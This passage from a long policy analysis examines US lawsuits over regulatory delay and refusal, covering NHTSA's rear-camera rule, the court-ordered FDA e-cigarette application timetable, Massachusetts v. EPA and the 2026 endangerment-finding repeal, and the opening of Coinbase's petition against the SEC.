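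The day before the suit, NHTSA had added cameras to its list of recommended features for new cars. Gulbransen told reporters that this was no substitute for a rule. In December the department asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it was still studying how cameras performed in real accidents. It gave no date for a rule, according to *NHTSA sends rear visibility rules to White House for review* (Shepardson, 2014).

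### One day before the hearing

On December 25, 2013, the budget office received a reworked version of the rule. This time the review took just over three months. The department issued the final rule on March 31, 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case. No judge ruled on the delay or on the meaning of "cannot be met".

The fairest way to judge how much the suit sped up the rule is to compare its release with the department's own target of January 2, 2015, which it beat by nine months. NHTSA's stated reason for not waiting longer was unrelated to the court. It had searched for crashes involving vehicles with cameras, found only two it could use, and concluded that it would learn little more by waiting. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Announces Final Rule Requiring Rear Visibility Technology* (2014) attributed the time taken to getting the policy right. The rule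 had also become easier to approve. By 2014 NHTSA expected 73% of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule, so its estimate of the annual cost had fallen to between $546 million and $620 million.

The December submission is weak evidence that the suit mattered. The previous review had lasted 19 months, so a department that meant to publish by January 2015 would have needed to submit the rule at about that time anyway. The speed of the second review and the date of publication are harder to explain without the suit. The department had missed every earlier date, then published ahead of one for the first time the day before a hearing at which its lawyers would have to defend the delay. OSHA had done much the same with its chromium rulemaking in 2002.

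The suit probably brought the rule forward by about nine months, or by more if NHTSA would have missed its January 2015 target as it had missed the others. NHTSA would probably have issued a rule even without the suit, since it had proposed one and drafted a final version long before anyone sued.

The rush did not produce a weak rule either. NHTSA kept the central requirement of its proposal, a view of an area 10 feet by 20 feet directly behind the vehicle. It dropped a requirement on display brightness and delayed some others, such as image size and durability, until the end of the phase-in. An earlier delay suit against the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, turned out worse for the people who brought it. Congress had ordered the department to complete a rulemaking on training for new truck drivers by 1993, and campaigners sued in 2002. The department settled and issued a rule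 by the agreed date in 2004. But according to Public Citizen's *In re Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety (truck driver training)*, the rule required no training in the skills needed to drive a truck safely.

### Who already had a camera

NHTSA gave carmakers the full four years that the Act allowed. The rule covered 10% of vehicles built from May 1, 2016, 40% of those built from May 1, 2017, and all of those built from May 1, 2018. Under the original plan, every new vehicle would have complied by September 2014.

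The industry as a whole had passed the 40% step before the phase-in began, though some carmakers may have had to catch up. Cameras were standard equipment on 46% of 2014-model vehicles sold in the United States, according to an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that Automotive Fleet reported. When the rule took full effect in May 2018, the IIHS put the share of new light vehicles with cameras at 97%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rearview Cameras Now Required Equipment on US Cars* (2018).

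Some of that growth probably came from carmakers preparing for a rule they knew was coming. NHTSA could not reliably separate this effect from ordinary demand, but it thought demand explained most of the increase. It expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one, around 2054, and attributed only 13 to 15 of those to the rule. On those figures, issuing the rule nine months early would save roughly ten lives over the lifetime of the vehicles affected.

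Later evidence suggests that the cameras work, though the evidence is more limited for small children. IIHS's *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016) compared vehicles in 22 states and found that those with cameras had 16% fewer backing crashes than those without. Most of those crashes involved one vehicle hitting another, since police often don't hear about accidents in driveways.

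The rule has also lasted. NHTSA endorsed it in 2018 under President Trump, whose administration was generally willing to revisit Obama-era rules. In a 2019 survey by Sunstein, about 56% of people said they would want at least $300 off to buy a car without a camera. People tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so these answers may overstate what cameras are worth to them. Still, NHTSA had estimated that a full camera system cost no more than $142, and the survey supports the agency's argument that the official estimates left out much of what drivers gain.

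### A deadline for the Secretary, a review at the White House

Congress set the deadline for the Secretary of Transportation. The Act set no deadline for the budget office, which answers to the president and gives final approval to new regulations, and the campaigners did not sue that office. An agency can therefore finish a draft on time and still miss its deadline if the office is slow to approve it.

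The budget office had a reasonable concern, since even in 2014 the measured costs exceeded the measured benefits. But Congress had already required a rule, and Sunstein and NHTSA both read the Act as binding even if every option cost more than it was worth. The budget office could press for a cheaper version, but it could not lawfully choose to have no rule. Holding the draft for 19 months had the same effect as having no rule during that time. Section 4 made the delay easier, because the Secretary could keep setting new dates while the draft sat at the White House.

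A court-ordered deadline would have let the Secretary tell the White House that he had to publish the rule by that date, whatever doubts remained about the cost. The approaching hearing may have had a similar effect, although the lower cost estimate probably helped too. Congress could have achieved some of this by capping the number of extensions or requiring the Secretary to report how long a draft had been under review.

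The review is still required. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Policies and Procedures for Rulemakings* (2025) requires its agencies to follow the statutes that govern their rules and the president's order on regulatory review. Outsiders have petitioned NHTSA about automated driving, and a major rule on that subject would have to go through the same office.

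## E-cigarettes: a court timetable for a fast-growing market

The campaigners in the chromium and camera cases wanted a rule, but the FDA, which regulates tobacco as well as food and drugs, already had one for e-cigarettes. The rule required the FDA to check each product before companies could sell it, and the FDA had put off those checks. When a judge set a deadline for companies to apply, the FDA received applications for more than 6.5 million products.

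Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs the FDA's approval to sell any tobacco product that was not on the American market on February 15, 2007. The company has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that the product will help existing users quit against the chance that it will attract people who don't use tobacco. The agency has 180 days to decide. Congress applied the law immediately to cigarettes and three other kinds of tobacco, and let the FDA add more by rule.

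The FDA began regulating e-cigarettes, cigars and other products under a rule that took effect on August 8, 2016. The rule covered about 25,000 products, and those that needed approval became unlawful at once because none had it. The FDA therefore promised temporarily not to enforce the requirement. Companies would have up to two years to submit applications, and could keep selling for one more year while the FDA reviewed them. The FDA set an end date because it thought an indefinite pause could put young people at risk.

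In August 2017, under a new administration, the FDA abandoned that limit. It postponed the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022 and let products stay on sale after that for as long as it took to decide on them, as Judge Paul Grimm recounted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2019). The agency did not ask for public comments first.

E-cigarette use then rose by 78% among high school students and 48% among middle school students between 2017 and 2018, according to the FDA's *Defendants' Status Report and Motion for Relief Under Rule 60(b)* (2024). The postponement probably explains only a small part of that rise. Under the schedule it replaced, companies could have sold their existing e-cigarettes without applying until November 2018, so the same products would have been on sale anyway. But the postponement removed any pressure on companies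 to prepare for a review while their teenage market was growing quickly.

### A delay in writing

The American Academy of Pediatrics, six other health organizations and five doctors sued the FDA in March 2018. Unlike OSHA, which had kept missing its own dates on chromium, the FDA had announced its delay in a document it called guidance. The plaintiffs could therefore ask the court to vacate the document as unlawful. They did not have to prove, as plaintiffs in a delay suit usually must, that the agency had taken too long under the TRAC factors.

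In March 2019 the FDA published a draft of a stricter policy, and Grimm put the case on hold until the agency finished it. The plaintiffs objected that the wait might last the rest of the year. The FDA replied that it would finish as quickly as possible, but Grimm wrote that he took this "with a grain of salt", given how slowly the agency had moved so far. He reopened the case and ruled for the plaintiffs on May 15.

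The FDA argued that the health groups had no standing because the guidance had not harmed them. Grimm disagreed, because reviews would have produced public information about the products' contents and health effects, which the groups needed for their work. Without it, they had to do more of the research and teaching themselves. The American Academy of Pediatrics had spent about 2,000 hours on e-cigarettes since the guidance came out.

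The FDA's main defense was the presumption from *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts cannot review a decision not to enforce. Grimm answered that the FDA had suspended a legal requirement for whole classes of products, not just declined to pursue a particular company, and that this amounted to changing a rule. Even if it did count as an enforcement decision, he said, Congress had limited the FDA's discretion by writing that it "shall" approve or deny each application within 180 days. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* said the ruling went against a "tidal wave of contrary decisions".

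After deciding that he could review the guidance, which was the harder question, Grimm held that it conflicted with the 2009 law and that the FDA should have used notice and comment, and he vacated it. The weak point in his reasoning is the line between a lawful pause of three years and an unlawful one of five or more. Everyone, including the health groups, accepted that the FDA could allow some grace period, so the difference is partly a matter of degree. The FDA's position was weakest on the second half of its policy, which let products stay on sale with no end date while the agency reviewed them.

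### Four months or ten

Vacating the guidance immediately removed protection from every unapproved e-cigarette, because the earlier application dates had already passed. Grimm asked both sides for proposals and chose between them that July in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019).

The health groups asked the court to require applications within 120 days. Products could then stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA reviewed them, and the FDA would report to the court every quarter. The FDA wanted Grimm to remand the matter and let the agency decide how to proceed. If he did set deadlines, it proposed ten months for applications and a year for review. It warned that a 120-day deadline would produce rushed applications that took longer to process, and that taking e-cigarettes off the market could send former smokers back to cigarettes.

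Industry groups and companies, including the e-cigarette makers Juul and NJOY, wanted to keep the 2017 guidance in force. They said they could not finish their applications without more formal instructions. The FDA disagreed, saying it readily gave informal advice and had authorized more than a thousand tobacco products under the statute alone. But 1,070 of those authorizations went to products that the FDA found substantially equivalent to older ones, and only 12 came through the full application that e-cigarettes would need.

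Judges normally send a case back to the agency and order nothing more, but Grimm relied on an exception for "extraordinary circumstances". Both sides agreed that teenage vaping was a public health crisis. He also found that companies had purposely avoided applying, despite the FDA's encouragement, and would probably use every delaying tactic unless they were given a deadline. He did not think the FDA was trying to thwart the law.

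Grimm adopted the FDA's proposed timetable of ten months plus one year. This was reasonable, because a judge has little basis for inventing one. In the chromium case, the Third Circuit had needed a mediator to get a timetable. Grimm saw no current need for quarterly reports, but he kept the power to reopen the matter.

Grimm described the extra year as a deadline for approval, but his order was weaker. It allowed products with timely applications to stay on sale, free from enforcement, for up to a year while the FDA considered them. It did not require the FDA to decide within the year, or to remove anything from sale afterwards.

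### Applications for 6.5 million products

In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the court moved the application deadline from May to September 9. Companies met it with thousands of submissions covering more than 6.5 million products, according to *Perspective* (Zeller, 2021), which Zeller wrote while he was the FDA's tobacco director. The total was about 260 times the number of products the 2016 rule was supposed to cover.

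The order probably encouraged this. An application filed on time could protect a product for up to a year, so a company had good reason to apply for every flavor and strength it sold, even when it had little evidence. One company applied for about 4.5 million products.

The FDA first checked whether each application was in the right form, then whether it contained enough information to review, and only then examined the science. In August 2021 it refused the 4.5 million applications at the second stage because they lacked an adequate environmental assessment. For flavored products that got further, it looked for strong evidence, such as a randomized trial, that they helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the risk to teenagers. It issued its first denials on August 26, and two weeks later it had denied more than 946,000 flavored products.

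By September 9, 2021, when the year of protection ended, the FDA had acted on about 93% of the applications. A single refusal letter accounts for more than two-thirds of the products, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Juul, which had the largest share of the market, was still waiting for a decision. The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN, which was one of the plaintiffs, complained about this in *FDA Fails to Meet Court-Ordered E-Cigarette Deadline* (2021).

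Staff can spot a missing document quickly, but a serious application takes a long time to read. A 2024 application for a brand of nicotine pouches ran to more than 25,000 pages, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA frustration sees tobacco companies choosing new path*. An agency that counts finished applications will therefore tend to reject the weakest first and leave the popular brands until last, even though those brands were the reason for the suit.

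Clearer instructions might have kept out some of the weakest applications. The FDA did not finish its rule on what an application must contain until October 2021, more than a year after applications were due. Companies had complained about the missing instructions in 2019. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the FDA had itself warned Grimm about rushed applications prepared without guidance, and its warning proved correct.

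Companies also sued over the mass denials. The Supreme Court sided with the FDA in one case in 2025, but in August 2026 an appeals court overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million flavored products. According to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026), the court held that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban".

### Reports every 90 days

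After September 2021, every e-cigarette without approval was being sold illegally, but little changed for the big brands. The health groups returned to court that November and pointed out that the FDA had decided applications only for products with minimal sales, and appeared to have taken no action against any company still waiting for a decision. The FDA did not dispute the second point.

In April 2022 Grimm added the reporting requirement he had thought unnecessary in 2019. The FDA had to report every 90 days on applications for eight named brands, including Juul, Vuse and NJOY, and for any other brand that reached 2% of sales. Each report had to forecast what share of these applications the FDA would have acted on by the end of each quarter. Grimm wrote that leaving the products most popular with young people unreviewed was inconsistent with the purpose of his judgment.

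The FDA had acted on 94% of these applications by March 2024 and on 185 of 186 by July 22. It said the last one was late because the company had recently made a major change to the application. The FDA then asked the court to stop requiring the reports, partly because a forecast about a single application could move share prices.

| | Plaintiffs' proposal | July 2019 order | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
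| Applications due | November 2019 | May 2020 | September 2020 |
| Protection during review ends | By November 2020 | By May 2021 | By September 2021, though the FDA left the big brands alone |
| FDA acts on the leading brands | Within the same period | Within the same period | 185 of 186 applications by July 2024 |

The suit brought the application deadline forward by almost two years, from August 2022 to September 2020. Its effect on the FDA's decisions is harder to measure. The FDA took almost three years longer to decide than Grimm had intended, but the 2017 guidance had set no limit. The reports probably helped, because they covered the applications the FDA had been slowest to decide and showed publicly each time its forecast slipped. They might have helped more if Grimm had ordered them in 2019, when the health groups first asked.

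Applications that the FDA had "acted on" were also not always settled. The FDA counted refusals to accept or file an application as actions, and it acknowledged that it had withdrawn some decisions and that courts had suspended or overturned others. In June 2022 it approved NJOY's tobacco and menthol versions of one device and denied the other flavors. NJOY asked for an internal review, which was still pending in August 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FDA Sued Over Years-Long Internal Review of Flavored ENDS MDO* (2025). Smaller companies not covered by the reporting duty could wait even longer. One that had applied before the September 2020 date sued the FDA in November 2025 after five years without an answer, according to Vaping360's *Naked 100 Manufacturer Sues FDA for PMTA Inaction*.

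### What happened to teenage use and the market

The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey found that 5.4 million middle and high school students used e-cigarettes in 2019. The number fell to 2.1 million in 2023 and about 1.6 million in 2024. The FDA cited the decline through 2023 when it asked to stop reporting.

The court order can explain only part of this decline, and probably a small part. The survey had already recorded a drop to about 3.6 million in early 2020, before any company had to apply and more than a year before the FDA denied its first flavored e-cigarette. Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019. The FDA announced in January 2020 that it would act against flavored cartridges, and schools closed soon afterwards. Later denials may have helped to keep use down, but nobody can separate their effect from that of these other changes with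 these figures.

The order had a clearer effect on what companies could sell lawfully, because it started the reviews sooner. By July 2024 the FDA had resolved more than 26 million of the roughly 27 million applications it had received and authorized 34 e-cigarettes. That number had risen to 45 by July 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Until May 2026, all the authorized products were tobacco- or menthol-flavored.

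When the FDA targeted flavored cartridges in 2020, teenagers moved to flavored disposables, and the FDA later observed a tenfold increase in the use of disposables among high school students. The shift followed from the FDA's choice of targets, which the court had not dictated. The court's order could do little about it because the timetable covered only products on sale by August 8, 2016. Newer disposables never had a grace period, so they were unlawful from the day they went on sale. Only enforcement could remove them, and courts rarely order an agency to enforce.

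The FDA's enforcement grew slowly. By September 2021, it had sent warning letters to 170 firms that together listed more than 17 million e-cigarettes and had not applied for approval. In 2023, a joint operation with customs officers at Los Angeles airport stopped about 1.4 million e-cigarettes. The FDA first seized tobacco products under its own statute in April 2024, when it and the U.S. Marshals took more than 45,000 e-cigarettes from a California warehouse. In September 2026, Rumney and Stempel (2026) still described sales of unauthorized products as booming.

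Some manufacturers also switched to synthetic nicotine, arguing that the 2009 law covered only nicotine from tobacco. In 2022 Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine and set its own timetable. Companies already selling such products had until May 14 to apply for approval, and products without approval could not legally be sold after July 13, even if their applications were still pending. The July deadline ruled out an open-ended pause like the one the FDA had allowed in 2017.

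In February 2023 the FDA rejected an industry request to tolerate sales of synthetic products while it reviewed them. The agency said it had no authority to permit such sales and cited Grimm's 2019 ruling as one of the difficulties. This is probably the best evidence that the suit influenced policy beyond the applications it directly concerned.

### Another pause in 2026

The FDA held to that position for about three more years. In October 2025 it was still warning companies not to sell products with pending applications, although the tobacco companies R.J. Reynolds and Altria had announced plans to do so. In March 2026 the acting head of its tobacco center said a pending application did not justify selling a product.

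The FDA's policy then changed within a week. On May 5 it authorized four e-cigarettes from the company Glas, including the first fruit flavors (FDA, 2026). Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that an FDA memo showed smokers who used the mango and blueberry versions were not significantly more likely to give up cigarettes than those who used a tobacco-flavored one. The FDA had previously expected flavored products to show such an advantage, but it waived that test because users had to unlock the device, which it thought made teenage use unlikely.

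On May 8 the FDA issued guidance that it would generally not prioritize enforcement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed the first two stages of screening. Applications for flavored e-cigarettes also had to include public health data. The FDA planned to publish a list of qualifying products. It again skipped public comment, and some enforcement officials learned of the change only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). The policy covers only applications filed since November 2021, so it does not help a company that met the court's 2020 deadline and is still waiting for a decision.

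Many of the original plaintiffs sued again in the same court on July 14. They argue that the FDA has repeated what Grimm found unlawful in 2019, and the two policies are very similar, since both let companies sell first and wait indefinitely for a decision. But Dickos (2026), in *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*, points out that Grimm's decision does not bind other judges, even in Maryland. The new policy is also narrower, because it covers only companies that have filed a reviewable application. In 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for organizations to show standing, which is probably why a pediatrician and a mother joined this suit. Even if the plaintiffs win, the FDA could decide case by case not to act against a product.

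In September 2026 two Altria subsidiaries and several Texas businesses also sued the FDA over its delays. They argue that the agency has never met the statutory 180-day limit and that its slowness rewards foreign competitors who ignore the law. One of the subsidiaries, NJOY, had opposed an early application deadline in 2019. The plaintiffs want the court to set aside the present review system and make the FDA build a new one. Later that month, the FDA announced that it was reconsidering how it reviews applications. Officials hope to speed up the authorization of products such as flavored vapes, according to press coverage cited in Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026).

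## Greenhouse gases, crypto-assets and fluoride: three refusals to make rules

In the e-cigarette case, the regulator kept postponing its decisions. A regulator can also end a delay suit by refusing the petition. The dispute is then about whether its reasons are good enough, rather than how long it took.

How closely a court examines those reasons depends largely on the statute. The Supreme Court overturned the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars because it conflicted with the wording of the Clean Air Act. An appeals court asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, only for a fuller explanation of its refusal to write rules for crypto-assets. When the EPA refused to act on fluoride in drinking water, a trial judge heard the scientific evidence and decided for himself.

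### The petition on car exhaust

On October 20, 1999, nineteen organizations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. They included Greenpeace, several solar energy groups and Public Citizen, which had lost its first chromium suit the year before. They relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, under which the head of the EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in his judgment, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

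The EPA's general counsel had written in a 1998 opinion that the law covered carbon dioxide, and his successor repeated this to Congress two weeks before the petition, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). But the agency had never used the power. It took fifteen months to ask for public comments on the petition and then received more than 50,000. Meanwhile, the White House asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the evidence. The council reported in 2001 that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and raising temperatures.

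The EPA refused the petition on September 8, 2003, almost four years after receiving it. The agency said the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate for climate change, and that regulating then would be unwise even if it had the power. It stressed the statement in the council's report that the link between the gases and the warming "cannot be unequivocally established".

Massachusetts and other states joined the campaigners in court. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2005, and each of the three judges on the panel wrote a separate opinion. On April 2, 2007, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

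### Whose land was flooding

The EPA argued that nobody had standing, because American cars contributed too little to climate change for a rule to help any particular plaintiff. One appeals judge had also thought that harm to "humanity at large" could not count as an injury to the people suing.

The Supreme Court found that Massachusetts had suffered a concrete injury as the owner of a large part of its coastline. Seas had risen by 10 to 20 centimeters during the twentieth century and were starting to cover that land, and the petitioners said that repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Only one petitioner needed standing, so the Court did not need to decide whether Greenpeace did. American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the majority thought it was enough that a rule cutting them would slow the damage, even if it did not solve the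 problem.

The majority added that Massachusetts deserved "special solicitude" because it was a state. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that Congress had treated public and private plaintiffs alike in this part of the Act, and he seems right about the text. But the Court also found that the state had suffered a particular injury as a landowner, the loss of coastline. The ruling therefore helps most where a widespread danger also damages something the plaintiff owns, and it makes a state a safer plaintiff than a campaign group.

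### Why a 1970 law covered a new risk

Justice Stevens then explained for the majority that the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* does not cover refusals to make a rule. Such refusals are rarer than decisions not to enforce, more often involve questions of law, and come with a public explanation. Courts can therefore review them, but the review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential".

Even under that lenient standard the EPA lost, because the majority thought that both of its reasons conflicted with the statute. On its power to regulate, the agency had offered several arguments:

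- Congress had designed the Act for local pollution, and carbon dioxide is spread fairly evenly around the world.
- Congress had considered binding limits on carbon dioxide from cars in 1990 and had not adopted them.
- In 2000 the Supreme Court had stopped the FDA from using its general power over drugs to regulate tobacco, and climate rules would have even larger economic and political effects.
- The only practical way to cut carbon dioxide from cars was to improve their fuel economy, and Congress had given that job to the Department of Transportation.

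Stevens began with the Act's definition of an air pollutant, which covers "any physical, chemical" or other substance that enters the outdoor air, and so includes carbon dioxide. The Act also defines "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate. He gave no weight to what Congress had declined to do in 1990, because a later Congress's inaction could not show what an earlier one had meant. He also distinguished greenhouse gases from tobacco. Treating tobacco as a drug would have forced the FDA to ban it, whereas the EPA would only limit emissions and would have to allow for cost and the time carmakers needed. The FDA had also told Congress for years that it had no power over tobacco, while the EPA had never disclaimed power over greenhouse gases before 2003. On fuel economy, he reasoned that two agencies could have overlapping duties and still avoid inconsistent rules.

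When Congress wrote section 202 in 1970, climate science was at an early stage and hardly came up in the debate. Stevens accepted that those lawmakers might not have known that burning fuel could warm the planet, but he thought they had used broad language on purpose, so that new circumstances and discoveries would not make the Act obsolete. A statute therefore covers a new danger if its words do, even if nobody in Congress had that danger in mind. The argument would have failed if Congress had simply listed the pollutants it knew about.

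### The duty to decide on the science

The EPA's second reason was that regulating now would be unwise, and it pointed out that the law left the matter to its "judgment". The Court replied that the judgment had to be about whether greenhouse gases from cars contribute to dangerous air pollution, and that the word was not "a roving license to ignore the statutory text".

The EPA therefore had to regulate if it found that the gases endangered health or welfare. It could avoid regulating only by finding that they did not contribute to climate change, or by giving a reasonable explanation for why it could not or would not decide. The EPA had instead cited voluntary programs, the president's negotiations with developing countries and the drawbacks of a piecemeal approach, none of which had anything to do with whether the gases were dangerous. Scientific uncertainty could excuse the EPA only if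 it was too profound for the agency to form a judgment, and in that case the EPA had to say so.

The justices sent the petition back to the EPA without setting a deadline or deciding whether the agency had to make an endangerment finding. But they had ruled out most of the easy grounds for refusing. The EPA would have had trouble denying that greenhouse gases warm the planet, since it had accepted in its refusal that human activity was causing them to accumulate and that temperatures were rising with them. Once it made an endangerment finding, it would have to issue a rule, because the statute uses the word "shall".

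### Sixteen years of climate rules

The EPA made the finding in December 2009, under President Obama, more than two and a half years after the ruling and ten years after the petition. In 2010 it set its first greenhouse gas standards for cars, starting with the 2012 model year. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the finding "the direct result" of the 2007 decision. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the finding became the legal foundation for most federal climate regulation.

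The suit may not have brought the first car standards forward by much, since an administration that wanted to regulate could have reversed the 2003 refusal without it. It probably did more to protect the standards afterwards. Without the ruling, carmakers and other opponents could have argued in every case that the EPA had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, citing what the agency itself said in 2003.

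On February 12, 2026, the EPA under President Trump repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, effective April 20. The agency had earlier attacked the science behind the finding, but its final rule rests on legal arguments, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. The EPA now says the pollutants it may regulate for cars under the Act do not include greenhouse gases. It also argues that such costly rules would need clear authorization from Congress, and that regulating vehicles would be futile.

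According to Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*, the EPA's position is that the Act does not cover climate effects reaching beyond a locality or region. This closely resembles its 2003 argument about local pollution. The claim of futility also resembles the earlier argument that American cars contribute too little to matter. The Court rejected that argument in 2007, although it was deciding who could sue and not what the EPA had to do.

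The EPA had good reason to choose legal arguments over scientific ones. It would have had to answer far more evidence than it faced in 2003 to deny the danger on scientific grounds, and a later administration could have restored the finding on the same evidence. If the courts agree that the Act doesn't cover climate change, no future EPA could restore the finding unless Congress changed the law.

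Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued on February 18, 2026, the day the repeal was published, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). A month later, according to the same database, Massachusetts brought a new *Massachusetts v. EPA* together with a dozen local governments, Washington, D.C., and 24 more states and territories. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on the EPA's side.

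A group of young plaintiffs asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the repeal during the case. Carmakers opposed them, saying they would have to take "drastic actions" to comply, such as restricting sales of cars with combustion engines (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). On October 5, the court refused to suspend the repeal. It also refused other challengers' request to pause the case while the EPA considered petitions complaining that the public had never been able to comment on the modeling behind the futility claim. The two sides had another thirty days just to propose a format for their written arguments, so a decision before 2027 seems unlikely, and there are no federal greenhouse gas standards for cars in the meantime.

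The EPA is applying the same theory to power plants. On September 17 it repealed carbon limits it had issued for them in 2024. It also proposed to withdraw its 2015 findings on their emissions, as Jones reports.

### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

The courts will judge the repeal under a different rule for reading statutes than the one that applied in 2007. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

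The end of *Chevron* deference both helps and hurts people who want an agency to use an old statute against a new danger. An agency that refuses a petition because it thinks it lacks the power can no longer ask the court to defer to that view, so petitioners with a good argument from the statute's text have a better chance than before. But if the agency agrees with them and writes a rule, it gets no deference either. A company that challenges the rule only has to convince the judges that a narrower reading is better, whereas under *Chevron* it had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable or that the statute clearly ruled it out.

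*Loper Bright* does not undo the reasoning of *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The majority in 2007 found the definition of an air pollutant unambiguous, so it did not need to defer to the EPA. Justice Scalia, dissenting, wanted to use *Chevron* because he thought the Court should accept the agency's narrow reading. *Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions in place, including those that relied on *Chevron*. The EPA says that its repeal follows "the best reading of" the Act, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports, but courts give that reading no extra weight for being the agency's.

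Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and courts then check only that the agency stays within its limits and reasons sensibly. Under Section 202, judges decide whether carbon dioxide is an air pollutant, but the EPA uses its own "judgment" to decide whether it endangers the public. A decision by the EPA not to find a danger, made after honestly weighing the science, would therefore be harder to overturn than a claim that it lacked the power to regulate.

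The major questions doctrine is a more serious problem for petitioners. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding matters of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use one section of the Clean Air Act to make the power industry shift from coal to gas or renewable energy without such permission. The EPA had made a similar argument about cars in 2003, saying that Congress would not have used general language to give it authority over something as important as climate change. The Court rejected that argument in 2007, but all five justices in the majority have since left.

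Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) think the repeal is almost certain to reach the Supreme Court. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that the Court has struck down some of the EPA's climate rules without showing interest in removing the finding they rest on, and that Congress has since passed laws that build on the EPA's authority. Car standards also look much more like traditional pollution control than an order to change the country's mix of power plants does. The challengers seem to have the better case on the wording of the Act, but it is much less certain that the present Court will agree.

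### Coinbase asks for rules

Coinbase, the petitioner in the crypto-asset case, wanted rules for its own industry. It runs a platform for trading crypto-assets, which are digital coins and tokens whose ownership is recorded on a ledger shared by many computers. If an asset is a security, like a share or a bond, its issuer must register it and publish information about it, and a platform that trades it must register too. To decide whether an asset was a security, the SEC used a 1946 Supreme Court test of whether people are investing money in a common enterprise and expecting profits from other people's efforts. Nobody could be sure how that test applied to each of the many assets on sale.

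In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC for rules on when a crypto-asset is a security and how a company could then comply. Judge Ambro (2025), in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, lists Coinbase's complaints about the existing rules. Many crypto networks have no central organization that could register anything. Brokers must keep physical possession or control of their customers' securities, but SEC staff generally did not accept that holding an asset's digital key counted. Coinbase also said that a rule on brokers' capital might force a parent company to put up a dollar of its own cash for each dollar of crypto-assets its broker held for customers.

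The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had not always been consistent. In May 2021 he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the SEC or its sister agency, and that only Congress could really fix this. Three months later he said there was "a lot of clarity" about how the law applied. Coinbase had an obvious commercial interest in friendlier rules, but companies have the same right to petition as campaigners.

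About nine months after filing the petition, Coinbase brought a delay suit to make the SEC explain the rules. It sued in the Third Circuit, the court that had ordered OSHA to act on chromium. On June 6, 2023, while that suit was pending, the SEC sued Coinbase in another court for breaking those rules by operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency.

Two weeks later the Third Circuit told the SEC to report on the petition by October 11. The SEC reported that day that its staff had made a recommendation but the commissioners had not yet decided. In December it refused the petition, seventeen months after receiving it. Coinbase believed that a November order from the court had hinted at an imminent ruling and prompted the refusal. Ambro was unconvinced, because the order had only let Coinbase file a response. The suit probably still sped up the answer, because the SEC had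 to report its progress to the court. But seventeen months is short compared with the nine years that the same court had found too long for OSHA.

### One paragraph of reasons

The SEC gave its reasons in a single paragraph. It disagreed that existing laws were unworkable for crypto-assets, it had other priorities, and it might want to learn from work already under way before changing the rules. It cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to support its freedom to set priorities, which the majority in that case had described before ruling against the EPA.

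Coinbase challenged the refusal and asked the Third Circuit to order a rulemaking. It argued that the SEC had to make a rule because it had changed its policy by suing crypto companies, and because crypto-assets had undermined an assumption behind the existing rules, that everyone in the market could comply with them. It also argued that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal.

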